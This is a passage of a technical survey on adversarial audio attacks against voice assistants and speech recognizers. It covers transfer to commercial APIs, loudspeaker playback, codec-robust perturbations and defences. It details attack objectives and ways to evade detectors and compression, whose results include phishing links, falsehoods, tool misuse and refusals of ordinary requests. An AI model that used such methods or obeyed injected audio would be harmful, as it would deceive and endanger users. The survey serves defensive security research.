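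Commercial services add hidden instructions of this kind, and they may also change the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested their prompt-injection attack, AudioHijack, on three commercial voice agents through the companies' APIs. Microsoft Azure's agent was a commercial version of Phi-4-Multimodal, and one of Mistral's was a commercial version of Voxtral-Mini. For each of these, the researchers used recordings they had computed on the corresponding open model. They tested the third agent, Mistral's Voxtral-Small, with the recordings made on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini, but its language model has 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion.

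For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers chose 50 trials that had succeeded locally and repeated them on the commercial agents:

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
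| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The tests on the first two agents were hardly black-box, because the attacker had the gradients of the same model, or nearly the same one, and lacked only the details of how the company runs it. The results show that when a company publishes a model's weights and also sells access to that model, attackers can use the weights to develop attacks on the paid service. They don't show that AudioHijack would work on a system such as GPT-4o-Audio, whose weights OpenAI hasn't released. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe transfer between model families as insufficient.

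Voxtral-Small is a somewhat harder target, and the attack did worse on it in almost every row. The success rate for the phishing link fell furthest, to 14%, perhaps because a single wrong character can spoil a web address. But even this model comes from the same developer as Voxtral-Mini and shares its encoder, so the two models' training probably has much in common.

Since every trial had already succeeded once, the local rate in this sample was 100% by construction. Some of the fall to between 52% and 98% is therefore ordinary bad luck on a second attempt, because the models choose their words partly at random. The larger drops probably have other causes as well, such as a different prompt format or an updated version of the model. (The researchers used the same tool definitions and sampling settings as before but didn't know how the services presented the tools to the model.)

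The selection also makes the attack look more reliable than it would be in practice, because each trial paired a recording with a question on which it had already worked. An attacker can test recordings locally and discard those that fail, but can't choose the user's question. The 50 trials may also represent very few recordings. In the main local experiment, each misbehaviour had two target sentences with one carrier each, so if the trials came from there, most rows could be based on two recordings per model.

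The commercial agents called tools that Chen, Wang and colleagues had defined for the test, such as web search and email. The trials did not include a consumer product with its own permissions and confirmation screens, and the researchers list integrated platforms and devices as future work. They reported the vulnerabilities to Microsoft Azure and Mistral, with proof-of-concept cases, and released their code and data.

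### Fine-tuned descendants of a public model

Many organizations take a public speech recognizer, train it further on their own recordings and keep the resulting weights private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping the weights private protects these models from adversarial audio. Their attacker has the public model, never queries the private one, and aims only to make the transcript wrong.

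The experiments used four public recognizers, two of them versions of Whisper, and fine-tuned each one separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The perturbation had to stay at least 27 dB below the speech, so for speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, no sample could change by more than about 0.0045.

Perturbations computed on the public models transferred to 12 private models fine-tuned from them, raising their average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The least affected private model still had an error rate of 68%. The average on the public models was 136%, so the attack was weaker on the fine-tuned models but still made their transcripts useless. Nafez and colleagues report that the vulnerability persisted with up to 1,000 hours of fine-tuning data.

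They also propose a defence, which is the TransferBreaker of the title. It changes the fine-tuning so that the private model minimizes

ℓ(f(x), y) + 4 · ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²

where f is the private model, ℓ its usual training loss, x the speech, y the correct transcript and δ a perturbation. The private model's internal features are h, the public model's are h₀, and d is the number of features. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean speech, and the second trains it to transcribe perturbed speech correctly. The third keeps the private model's features for perturbed speech close to the public model's features for the clean version.

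Half of the training perturbations come from the public model's gradients alone, because the expected attacker would use those. The other half start with the public model's gradients and shift gradually towards the private model's. Standard adversarial training uses only the private model's gradients, so it trains the model on many perturbations that this attacker would never find.

| Fine-tuning method | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, attack from public model |
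|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

An attacker who knows about the defence can regain some of the attack's effectiveness. Nafez and colleagues simulated this by applying TransferBreaker to the public model with different data and computing perturbations on the resulting model. In six tests on Polish and Portuguese, these perturbations produced error rates of 37% to 49% on the defended models, compared with 17% to 33% for perturbations from the original public model. The attacker needs a similar dataset and the computing power to fine-tune, but no access to the private model.

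These findings make it more plausible that a perturbation computed on public Whisper weights would disturb an audio-language model with a retrained Whisper encoder. But the fine-tuned recognizers kept the decoder whose gradients the attacker used, whereas audio-language models replace it. The attack also only had to cause transcription errors.

### Unrelated speech recognizers

Transfer can fail almost completely when the two recognizers have less in common. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack on live speech in which a small network takes in the first few seconds of a sentence and a language model predicts the next words. The network uses the audio and the predicted words to generate a three-second perturbation, 20 dB below the speech, for the next part of the sentence.

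The researchers trained this network against wav2vec 2.0. In the strongest setting, the attack raised that recognizer's word error rate from 2% to 36%. With the same perturbations, HuBERT, a related recognizer, had an error rate of 19%. The perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper-small, whose error rate averaged 4.4% across all settings, compared with about 4% on clean speech. The result on Whisper was no different when the researchers trained the network against HuBERT instead, gave it a transcript of the upcoming words, or used one fixed perturbation for every recording.

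The researchers conclude that Whisper's design is the main reason the attack failed, since four versions of it failed in the same way. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take in the raw waveform and label each short slice of sound. Whisper starts from a spectrogram, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged passage. It was also trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. Because these differences occur together, the test can't show which one matters. It also included no surrogate that resembles Whisper.

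Whisper's resistance depends heavily on which model the attack was developed on. Nafez and colleagues developed attacks on Whisper that caused models derived from it to fail. The attack by Liao, Zhang and colleagues even transferred in the opposite direction, from Whisper-small to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, though their different method may partly explain the contrast. Still, an attacker who knows that a target uses a Whisper encoder has good reason to start from Whisper.

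### Tests on newer commercial models

Several studies have attacked more recent commercial voice models, but with spoken words instead of optimized perturbations. Liu and colleagues tested disguised voice commands on 11 models, including Gemini 3 Pro. They suggest that models with better audio perception may be more vulnerable because they detect the attacker's voice as well as the user's. The attack succeeded least often on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but this model carried out only 42% of users' own instructions without an attack and 10% with one. Its low attack success rate may therefore reflect poor instruction following rather than useful security.

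*The Alignment Curse* (2026) reports that text jailbreaks read aloud transfer well between models. Prompts that wrap a harmful request in persuasive arguments averaged a 71% success rate on models other than the one used to write them, and another method averaged 58%. The spoken text jailbreaks in AUDIOJAILBREAK did much worse, partly because many were too long for the models.

Wording probably transfers better than noise because a persuasive argument means roughly the same thing to any model that understands English, while a perturbation depends on one network's weights. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) claims a similar advantage for tone of voice, reporting that changing the delivery of synthetic speech raised success rates on GPT-4o Realtime by 7% to 11% relative to AdvWave. But AdvWave's original attack on GPT-4o also worked by rewording requests, so the result may compare two kinds of synthetic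 speech rather than speech with noise.

None of these attacks tests how the newer models respond to an optimized perturbation. Outside researchers could test these models with recordings optimized on open models, as in the GPT-4o-Audio trial, but a failed attack would be hard to interpret because the open model might be too different from the target. The companies have the weights, so they could run the white-box attack on their own models.

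## Playback tests through loudspeakers and microphones

In the commercial trials, the models received the recordings as files. An attacker who plays a sound near someone else's phone needs the perturbation to still work after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 perturbations stopped working when played aloud. Later attacks have done better, mainly by simulating the distortion from playback while computing the perturbation.

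### What a room does to a perturbation

A microphone picks up the sound that travels straight from the loudspeaker, followed by weaker copies that bounced off walls and furniture. Suppose one copy travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound and arrives 10 milliseconds later at half the strength. A 1,000 Hz tone completes exactly ten cycles in that time, so the copy reinforces it and makes it 1.5 times as strong. A 1,050 Hz tone played at the same strength completes ten and a half cycles, so the copy cancels half of it and leaves it a third as strong as the 1,000 Hz tone.

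A real room adds thousands of such copies. People still understand the words, but the copies can disrupt a perturbation because it depends on the combined effect of many small changes. In the frequency audit of AdvWave-P, deleting a single band from a finished perturbation usually stopped it from working.

Playback timing can also change the spectrogram. A typical spectrogram starts a new window every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples. The attacker can't control where in a window the playback begins, so each window may hold a slightly different stretch of the perturbation than it did during optimization.

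Background noise makes very quiet perturbations useless. Conversation is roughly 60 decibels and a quiet room roughly 30, so a change more than about 30 dB below the speech is quieter than the room. The perturbations in *SpeechGuard* were 62 to 68 dB below the speech. Loudspeakers and microphones also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and small loudspeakers reproduce little bass.

### Averaging over simulated distortions

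The usual remedy is expectation over transformations. The attacker minimizes the average loss over random distortions T of the recording, instead of the loss on the clean version:

minimize E_T [ − log P(y | T(x + δ)) ]

No computer can average over every possible distortion, so each gradient step draws a few at random. For echo, T is convolution with a room impulse response r, which describes how a room echoes a click:

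((x + δ) ∗ r)[n] = Σₖ r[k] · (x + δ)[n − k]

Each r[k] gives the strength of the copy that arrives k samples late. In the example above, r is 1 at k = 0, 0.5 at k = 160 and zero elsewhere. With M room impulse responses, the attacker solves

minimize (1/M) Σᵢ − log P(y | (x + δ) ∗ rᵢ)

Convolution only multiplies and adds, so gradients pass through it easily. In AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen, Song and colleagues draw five room impulse responses at each step. For a universal clip that follows a user's question, they also average over five questions, so every step requires 25 runs of the model.

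In AudioHijack, Chen, Wang and colleagues average over user instructions instead of rooms. They start their echo-like kernels from a room impulse response, but only to make the perturbation sound natural. Neither step prepares it for playback in a real room.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, measured how much each simulated distortion contributes to an attack on a speech recognizer, not a language model. Protopopov simulated more than 700 box-shaped rooms, each with a sofa and a curtain, and used all of them at every step. Protopopov also added random silence around the recording to simulate time shifts and applied a filter that passed 50 to 8,000 Hz to simulate the loudspeaker and microphone. Each finished recording was then played ten times from a portable speaker to a laptop, and the transcripts were compared with the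 target sentence.

| Distortions simulated | Exact transcripts | Word error rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40% | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| All except speaker and microphone | 20% | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| All except time shifts | 10% | 24% | 5.0 hours |
| All except rooms | 0% | 87% | 1.1 hours |

The numbers of exact transcripts differ by only a few playbacks, so the word error rates are more informative. Without simulated rooms, almost none of the target sentence appeared in the transcripts. The test may understate the importance of the loudspeaker and microphone, because audio with 16,000 samples per second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so the filter would have removed only the deepest bass.

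All four recordings also came from a version of the attack that penalized audible changes. Without the penalty, even the full simulation never produced an exact transcript, and its word error rate was 44%. Protopopov had expected the penalty to weaken the attack. It probably helped because the optimizer had to run for 11.5 hours instead of one to satisfy it.

### Playing a command to a phone

Sadasivan and colleagues used audio played through the air to make Qwen2-Audio write chosen commands, without simulating rooms. They applied up to three random distortions during optimization. Translation cuts the adversarial noise at a random point and swaps the two pieces to simulate a time shift. Additive noise changes each sample by up to 0.02. SpecAugment blanks out up to ten random frequency bands and converts the result back into sound.

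An HP Chromebook played four seconds of optimized noise with a maximum amplitude of 0.1, and an iPhone 15 recorded it. The recording was then given to the model. The attack never worked when the optimization used no distortions, translation alone, or translation plus added noise. Translation plus frequency masking raised the success rate to 70%, and all three distortions together raised it to 100%.

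These percentages come from ten outputs with different random seeds, so 70% means seven outputs. Changing the seed can change the model's choice of words, but not the room or the position of the phone. If each condition used a single recording, as seems likely, the 100% result means that the attack succeeded in all ten outputs from one playback. The attack clearly can survive a loudspeaker and a microphone, but the test gives little idea of how often it would.

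Frequency masking probably helps because it keeps the perturbation from depending on any one band. A perturbation that still works with random bands missing may also work when an echo cancels some of them. This might explain why Sadasivan and colleagues didn't need simulated rooms but Protopopov did. Distance might also matter, since a phone close to the loudspeaker receives mostly direct sound. The two experiments used different models and equipment, and neither compared masking with simulated echo on the same target.

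### Disrupting another person's speech

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested whether noise from a loudspeaker could stop the model from understanding another person's speech. They optimized the noise against Qwen2-Audio's encoder with the same three distortions, then played it from the Chromebook along with 25 clips of read speech. The iPhone recorded the mixture, and the model transcribed each recording four times, giving 100 transcripts. As controls, they recorded the speech with no added noise and with random noise of similar magnitude.

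Average perplexity was about 1 with no added noise, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with optimized noise. Random noise had a much smaller effect than optimized noise, so loudness alone doesn't explain the increase. One test sentence said that Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing. The model transcribed it correctly with random noise, but with optimized noise it wrote "Peter, look at the front of this dino."

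When the researchers had mixed speech and noise digitally, average perplexity was 1.35 with random noise and 10.3 with optimized noise. So playback didn't obviously weaken the attack, although the digital test used different clips and noise optimized without the three distortions. The standard deviation with optimized noise was 17.4, larger than the average, so some transcripts must have had very high perplexity while many others had much less. The playback test has no word error rate, so it doesn't show how many words the model got wrong.

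### An attack after the user's question

Chen, Song and colleagues ran a more realistic test in a 10 by 4 metre room with noise from an air conditioner, a ticking clock, murmured conversation outside and traffic. A smart speaker played the attack, and an iPhone 15 Plus recorded it.

The first test used jailbreaks in which the attacker controls the whole request, played from 2 metres away. On Qwen-Audio, 88% of the requests succeeded at least once in ten tries. That is consistent with seven out of eight, as is the digital attack's 87.5% on this model. Playback does not seem to have lowered the success rate, but eight requests are too few to detect a moderate drop.

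They also tested the clip that is played after a user's question to force a rude refusal, using a second loudspeaker to play the questions. Both loudspeakers stood 1 metre from the phone. When they were on opposite sides of it, the attack on Qwen-Audio succeeded at least once in ten tries for every question. When they were on the same side, 60 degrees apart, it did so for 70% of the questions, so the arrangement of the loudspeakers can matter a good deal.

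The appended clip never worked when it was optimized without simulated echo, even though its amplitude was limited only by the range of valid audio. Making a perturbation louder therefore does not make up for leaving simulated echo out of the optimization. This failure also reduces the doubt about the GPT-4o-Audio trial, where the clip's spoken instruction might have worked without any perturbation. The same kind of instruction was apparently not enough on Qwen-Audio, unless the loud perturbation drowned it out.

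Chen, Song and colleagues also played earlier attacks through a loudspeaker. The success rate of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method fell to 0%. VoiceJailbreak, which places a request within a spoken fictional story and doesn't perturb the audio, succeeded about as often as it had when the audio was supplied as a file.

They then moved the loudspeakers further away, on opposite sides of the phone, and tested the appended clip on eight models. Each cell gives the share of trials in which the attack succeeded, followed by the share of questions for which it succeeded at least once in ten tries.

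| Model | 1 metre | 2 metres | 3 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 84% / 100% | 68% / 92% | 44% / 70% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 82% / 100% | 66% / 90% | 42% / 68% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% / 100% | 66% / 90% | 42% / 68% |
| Mini-Omni | 80% / 100% | 64% / 88% | 40% / 66% |
| BLSP | 80% / 100% | 64% / 88% | 40% / 66% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 78% / 98% | 62% / 86% | 38% / 62% |
| LLaSM | 66% / 94% | 48% / 72% | 28% / 46% |
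| Qwen-Audio | 70% / 100% | 40% / 40% | 22% / 30% |

Success on the at-least-once measure fell from 94–100% at 1 metre to 30–70% at 3 metres. A drop is expected from the acoustics, because direct sound weakens by about 9.5 dB between 1 and 3 metres while the echo in a room weakens much less, so the microphone receives proportionally more echo.

The individual figures are less trustworthy than the downward trend. Mini-Omni2 and Qwen2-Audio have identical rates in all six measurements, and so do Mini-Omni and BLSP, which would be a remarkable coincidence for such different models. All the single-trial rates are also even whole percentages. Ten tries on each of 50 questions would make 500 trials, which should often produce fractions of a percent, so these rates may come from fewer trials. Qwen-Audio's two rates at 2 metres are equal, which is also odd because it would mean that each question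 succeeded either every time or never.

An attacker in this position also has to notice when the user stops talking. Chen, Song and colleagues built a device that detects the end of speech and triggers a loudspeaker after an average of 25 milliseconds. In a separate test on Qwen-Audio, the attack's success rate stayed close to 100% with gaps of up to 100 milliseconds.

### Playback without preparation

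Gupta and colleagues didn't simulate any distortions while optimizing their jailbreaks for SALMONN, so their test shows how playback affects perturbations that weren't optimized to survive it. They played nine of the altered recordings in a quiet room and recorded them with an iPhone 12. The paper gives the distance as "4s", presumably a misprint. The average success rate fell from 30.0% to 12.8%, a larger drop than from random silences, a noise remover or a frequency filter, the other degradations they tested.

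The strongest of the nine recordings, a quiet version of the mountain question, had the largest drop in success rate, from 56.7% to 13.3%. After playback, none of the recordings exceeded about 18%. Gupta and colleagues say that many jailbreaks kept a considerable success rate, but the baseline for unoptimized noise was already 8%. Playback seems to have removed most of the gain from optimization, though the comparison is only approximate because they didn't play the unoptimized noise through the loudspeaker.

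### What real products add

In all the language-model tests above, the phone served only as a microphone. The researchers gave its recording to an open model whose gradients they had used to prepare the attack. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) proposes inaudible spoken jailbreaks instead, partly because it considers such white-box access unrealistic for products that companies offer only through an API. None of the playback tests tried a perturbation made for one model on another, so the losses from transfer and from playback could add up. The tests also covered few rooms and devices, and the distance results come from a single room and a single phone.

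Real assistants process sound before the language model receives it. Many use echo cancellation, which subtracts the device's own loudspeaker output from the microphone signal. This could remove much of an attack hidden in a video playing on the victim's phone, but not one played through somebody else's loudspeaker. Noise suppression, compression and resampling might damage either kind of attack. The playback tests didn't include a commercial assistant's processing chain.

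Wake words are another obstacle. An assistant often uses a small, separate detector to listen for its name, and noise that makes Qwen2-Audio write the name may not trigger that detector. An attacker can avoid this problem by playing a clip after the user has woken the device and asked a question, but the assistant might start answering before the clip plays. Chen, Song and colleagues argue that an early answer would offer little protection because newer systems keep listening and let users interrupt, but they didn't test this on a deployed assistant.

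A product could also check whether a command comes from its owner's voice. Liu and colleagues doubt that ordinary speaker verification would be enough, because it copes poorly with noise, slows the conversation and requires enrolled voices on devices that several people may use. Their tests of an attack that hides real spoken commands under a user's speech came closer to testing a product than the perturbation experiments did. The team varied the distance, angle and overlap with the user's speech, and tried selected attacks on a commercial Doubao AI smartphone with human volunteers. They describe the physical results as evidence from individual cases specific to the devices and settings they tested. The attack's success doesn't show that an optimized perturbation would work on the same phone, because spoken words generally survive playback in a room much better than a pattern tuned to one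 model.

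## Tests of compression, filtering, detection and robust training

A company running a voice service can process each recording before the model receives it, check recordings and answers for signs of an attack, or change the model. Researchers have tested all three approaches, though often only with perturbations computed for an undefended model. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and plans for it, is a much harder test.

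### What compression throws away

Codecs such as MP3 and AAC shrink a recording by storing it less precisely where a listener wouldn't notice. They split each short stretch of sound into frequency bands, estimate how much error the louder sounds nearby would hide, and round the values in each band accordingly. If the codec rounds to multiples of 0.05, a perturbation that raises a value from 0.40 to 0.41 disappears, because the codec still stores 0.40. Quiet perturbations are especially likely to be removed because they sit where the rounding is coarsest.

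Neural codecs learn what to discard. EnCodec, a widely used one, starts like an audio tokenizer, replacing each feature vector with the nearest codebook entry. A second codebook then approximates the error left by the first, and so on:

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

where r₁ is the original feature vector and qₖ is the entry in codebook k nearest to rₖ. A decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries. With two codebooks (1.5 kilobits per second) only the broad shape of the speech survives, while 32 codebooks (24 kilobits) preserve much finer detail.

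Sadasivan and colleagues tested EnCodec and two simpler defences against the noise that makes Qwen2-Audio write a wake phrase. They used both the original file and an iPhone recording of it played through a loudspeaker. Without a defence, both versions made the model write the phrase every time.

| Processing | Original file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
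| Sampling rate × 0.4, × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25%, 50% or 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

The phone recording was more fragile, probably because playback had already damaged the perturbation. Each percentage again comes from ten outputs, and the test didn't measure how well the model understood ordinary speech after the same processing. Sadasivan and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, but they expect one to succeed. Their noise had failed under time shifts until they included such shifts in the optimization.

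### An attack trained through a codec

Ordinary codecs were less effective against AUDIOJAILBREAK. After MP3 or AAC compression, or added white noise, at least one of ten jailbreak attempts still succeeded for more than 20% of requests. The clip that forces a rude refusal succeeded in over 90% of trials. That figure is weaker evidence that the perturbation survived, because the clip's spoken instruction sometimes worked without it, and compression leaves speech intact.

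Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, built an attack specifically to survive compression. It changes EnCodec's feature vectors instead of the waveform and solves

minimize L( f( C_b( D(z + δ) ) ), y ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where z holds the carrier's features before quantization, D is EnCodec's decoder, C_b is the Opus codec at bitrate b, f is the audio-language model and y is the target text. Opus is common in internet calls and voice messages. The attack draws b at random from five bitrates between 16 and 128 kilobits per second, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one setting. Opus provides no gradient, so the attack uses the straight-through estimator, which treats the codec as the identity when computing gradients. The first 300 of 1,000 steps leave Opus out, and every second step after that includes it.

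In one test, Roh and colleagues used 50 spoken banking requests to try to make Qwen2-Audio give a reply that bypassed a security check. They compared their attack with one that changed the waveform directly but used the same Opus training and had about the same signal-to-noise ratio. They counted an attack as successful when the target text appeared word for word.

| Codec, 64 to 192 kilobits per second | EnCodec features changed | Waveform changed |
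|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80–88% | 22–26% |
| MP3, not used in training | 74–90% | 22–24% |
| AAC, not used in training | 2% | 0% |

Roh and colleagues attribute the gap to the frequencies each attack uses. Their attack put 88% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, where codecs are most accurate, compared with 70% for the waveform attack. Within any one band, Opus distorted both perturbations about equally. But the waveform attack did no better at 192 kilobits per second than at 64, although Opus discards much less at the higher rate. Compression may therefore not be the only thing that limited its success.

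AAC isn't always as effective as it was in this test. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the same kind of attack survived AAC for 54% to 66% of banking requests and 42% to 84% of music recordings. An attacker could also include AAC when training the attack, which this experiment did not do.

Compression makes the attack harder. On a music task, the success rate of an attack trained without Opus fell to zero at 32 kilobits per second and below. The perturbation was also loud, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB, or roughly a quarter of the carrier's power. Carlini and Wagner likewise needed a louder perturbation to survive MP3. The codec tests covered Opus, MP3 and AAC but not G.711, the traditional telephone codec, even though the banking scenario involves a phone call.

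### Neural codecs and the quality of the gradient

A neural codec's robustness to an adaptive attack depends heavily on how the attacker estimates the gradient. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested this in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, using two speech recognizers, not language models. They first used attacks that ignored the codec, with a perturbation budget of 0.001. The table gives word error rates for these attacks.

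| Codec applied | Whisper-base | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3, 8 kilobits per second | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus, 4.5 kilobits | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec, 4.5 kilobits | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Mimi, a newer neural codec, 4.4 kilobits | 8.9% | 5.2% |

On clean speech with no codec, the rates were 5.3% and 3.9%. wav2vec 2.0 performed worse with MP3 or Opus than under the attack alone, because such low bitrates damage the speech itself. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about these codecs at the higher bitrates that music and calls normally use.

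The researchers next gave the attacker full knowledge of EnCodec, again using the straight-through estimator for the gradient. Whisper's error rate was 7.1% at a budget of 0.005, lower than the 10.5% from the unaware attack at a fifth of that budget. An informed attacker with a larger budget should not do worse, so EnCodec's apparent improvement is a sign that the optimizer was failing.

Prescott and colleagues then replaced each hard codebook choice with a weighted blend during optimization, much as AudioHijack does for tokenized language models. The weights gradually shifted towards a single entry, and the final test used the real codec. This attack raised error rates substantially and largely removed the apparent advantage of using a moderate number of codebooks. However, it only garbled transcripts, and forcing a chosen sentence through a low-bitrate neural codec may still be much harder.

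### Filters and noise removal

Filtering out part of the spectrum can stop a finished perturbation. When Chen, Kim and colleagues deleted a random continuous half of the frequency bands from the perturbation in their frequency audit of AdvWave-P, the attack's success rate fell to 1.5% on average across 50 requests. They left the speech intact, but a real filter can't separate it from the perturbation and would remove half the bands from both.

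An attacker who knows which frequencies will survive a filter can also optimize within them. In the audit, this usually worked with a random half of the spectrum, but success was only 0% to 40% with one or two bands. A filter would therefore probably have to remove most of the spectrum, which would badly degrade the speech. The defence ALMGuard instead adds a fixed perturbation to frequency bands selected to reduce jailbreaks without spoiling transcription. The audit compared these bands with random ones, but the results were inconclusive and the comparison didn't test the defence as a whole.

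Zhang and colleagues applied a wider range of processing to T-SemAttack, which pushes speech features away from their original values. They measured the word error rate of VibeVoice-ASR, a recognizer the attack hadn't used, and applied the same processing to speech with random noise.

| Processing | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| DeepFilterNet3, a noise remover | 1.1% | 37.8% |
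| Resampling | 5.3% | 55.8% |
| AudioPure | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| Frequency filter | 20.3% | 71.1% |
| Change of speed | 57.5% | 89.9% |

AudioPure, which adds noise to the recording and uses a generative model to reconstruct clean sound, worked best. Some defences cause much of the error themselves. In the column for random noise, a change of speed alone made more than half of the words wrong. DeepFilterNet3 hardly helped on Whisper, one of the encoders used to compute the attack, lowering the error rate from 126% to 114%. The paper calls these defences adaptive, but the attack was not designed to get around any of them, so an attacker who planned for them might cause more errors.

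### Warning prompts

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a written warning, a defence that takes very little effort to add. They gave Voxtral-Mini a prompt with examples of normal and attacked conversations, then played it recordings from AudioHijack, their prompt-injection attack. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and fell further only for refusing ordinary requests and giving phishing links.

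Warnings worked somewhat better against jailbreaks. On Qwen2-Audio, a reminder to answer responsibly lowered AUDIOJAILBREAK's success rate from 90% to 64%, and examples of refusals lowered it to 61%, where success means that at least one of ten tries worked. Neither had any effect on the clip whose spoken words demand a rude refusal, perhaps because nothing in that request looks dangerous. An attacker who expects a warning could include it in the contexts used for optimization, but neither experiment tested this.

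### Detecting an attack

Content filters similarly miss some attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all of the harmful answers that AUDIOJAILBREAK produced with plain spoken requests but none of the forced rude refusals. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead asked the model to compare its answer with the user's instruction and report any mismatch. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. If 10 of 10,000 recordings contained an attack, it would catch about three and raise about 400 false alarms. The check did worst when the attack made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing, since such answers look like ordinary failures.

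Other detectors rely on the fragility of perturbations. One hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change:

D = KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after hiding, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.85, meaning that it gave a random attacked recording a more suspicious score than a random clean one 71% to 85% of the time (guessing gives 50%). At the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, both rates were still 21% to 36%.

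WaveGuard detects attacks by comparing a model's output before and after mildly distorting the audio. It was designed for speech recognizers, where a changed transcript reveals the attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues had to compare next-word probabilities instead, because an open-ended answer can change for harmless reasons. They tried four distortions, including resampling and filtering, and detection had an AUC below 0.6 with each. They suggest that the distortions don't remove AudioHijack's echo-like changes.

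The best detector used the model's attention, which shifts towards the altered audio during these attacks. For each answer, it subtracted the attention on the user's context from the attention on the audio in every head and layer. A linear classifier then separated normal from attacked cases. The detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

Chen, Wang and colleagues then made the attack less conspicuous by lowering its target attention share from 1.5% to 1%, which reduced attack success by at most 10 percentage points. The classifier now caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. If only the attacks had changed, about 97% of its alarms should still have been correct, so the researchers probably retrained the classifier on the modified attack. That would make the lower detection rate more worrying. The change to the attack was also small. A more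 determined attacker could add the classifier's score to the loss and minimize that score directly.

### Correcting activations at run time

SPIRIT, a defence by Djanibekov and colleagues, patches the model's activations as it runs and needs no retraining. It removes noise from the recording and runs the model on both the original and denoised versions. It then finds the few percent of neurons whose activations differ most between the two runs and replaces their values with those from the denoised run before the model answers. This takes about three times the usual computation.

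On Qwen2-Audio, the best versions stopped up to 99% of attacks that had worked on the undefended model. The table shows the loss of performance on ordinary audio, measured by word error rate on read speech and a score out of 10 for answers to questions about sounds.

| Defence | Word error rate | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.77 |
| White noise of up to 0.02 per sample | 7.3% | 5.96 |
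| Noise reduction alone | 3.4% | 6.28 |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 2.9% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 3.2% | 6.80 |

Patching the language model preserved the quality of answers but raised transcription errors by about a fifth. However, the safety tests used a different version of the defence from the tests of answer quality and transcription. For the safety tests, the researchers patched in activations from the original, unaltered recording, which a real service wouldn't have. The other tests used the noise-reduced version, as a real service would.

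Noise reduction alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, so the realistic version would probably have stopped most of them too. This also makes it unclear how much patching adds to safety. The clearer benefit of patching is that it harms normal answers less than noise reduction alone does.

The defence was tested against an attacker who knew the model's weights but didn't know about the defence. MBZUAI's own account of the work, *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), nevertheless presents the defence as holding up against a fully informed attacker. An attacker who knew about it could optimize a perturbation that still works after noise reduction. Sadasivan and colleagues' wake-phrase noise suggests this is possible. It survived what appears to be the same noise-reduction software in seven of ten outputs, perhaps because it had been trained with random gaps in the spectrum.

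### Training on attacked speech

Adversarial training builds attacks into the training itself. Alexos, Peri and colleagues, in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, alternated between two kinds of training pass. In one, they computed a perturbation that pushed the current model towards agreeing to a harmful spoken request, then adjusted the weights so that the model refused the perturbed recording:

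- find δ that minimizes L(f(x + δ), agreement)
- adjust the weights to minimize L(f(x + δ), refusal)

The other pass trained the model to answer harmless questions. The team used four hours of synthetic harmful speech and up to 150 hours of harmless speech, with two small models based on Flan-T5.

The attacks used the trained models' own gradients, which makes this test more demanding than most of the others. The table shows the share of 66 harmful requests that still received a safe answer after 50 attack steps.

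| Training | 800 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial, 25 hours of harmless speech | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial, 50 hours | 33.3% | 60.6% |
| Adversarial, 150 hours | 19.7% | 71.2% |
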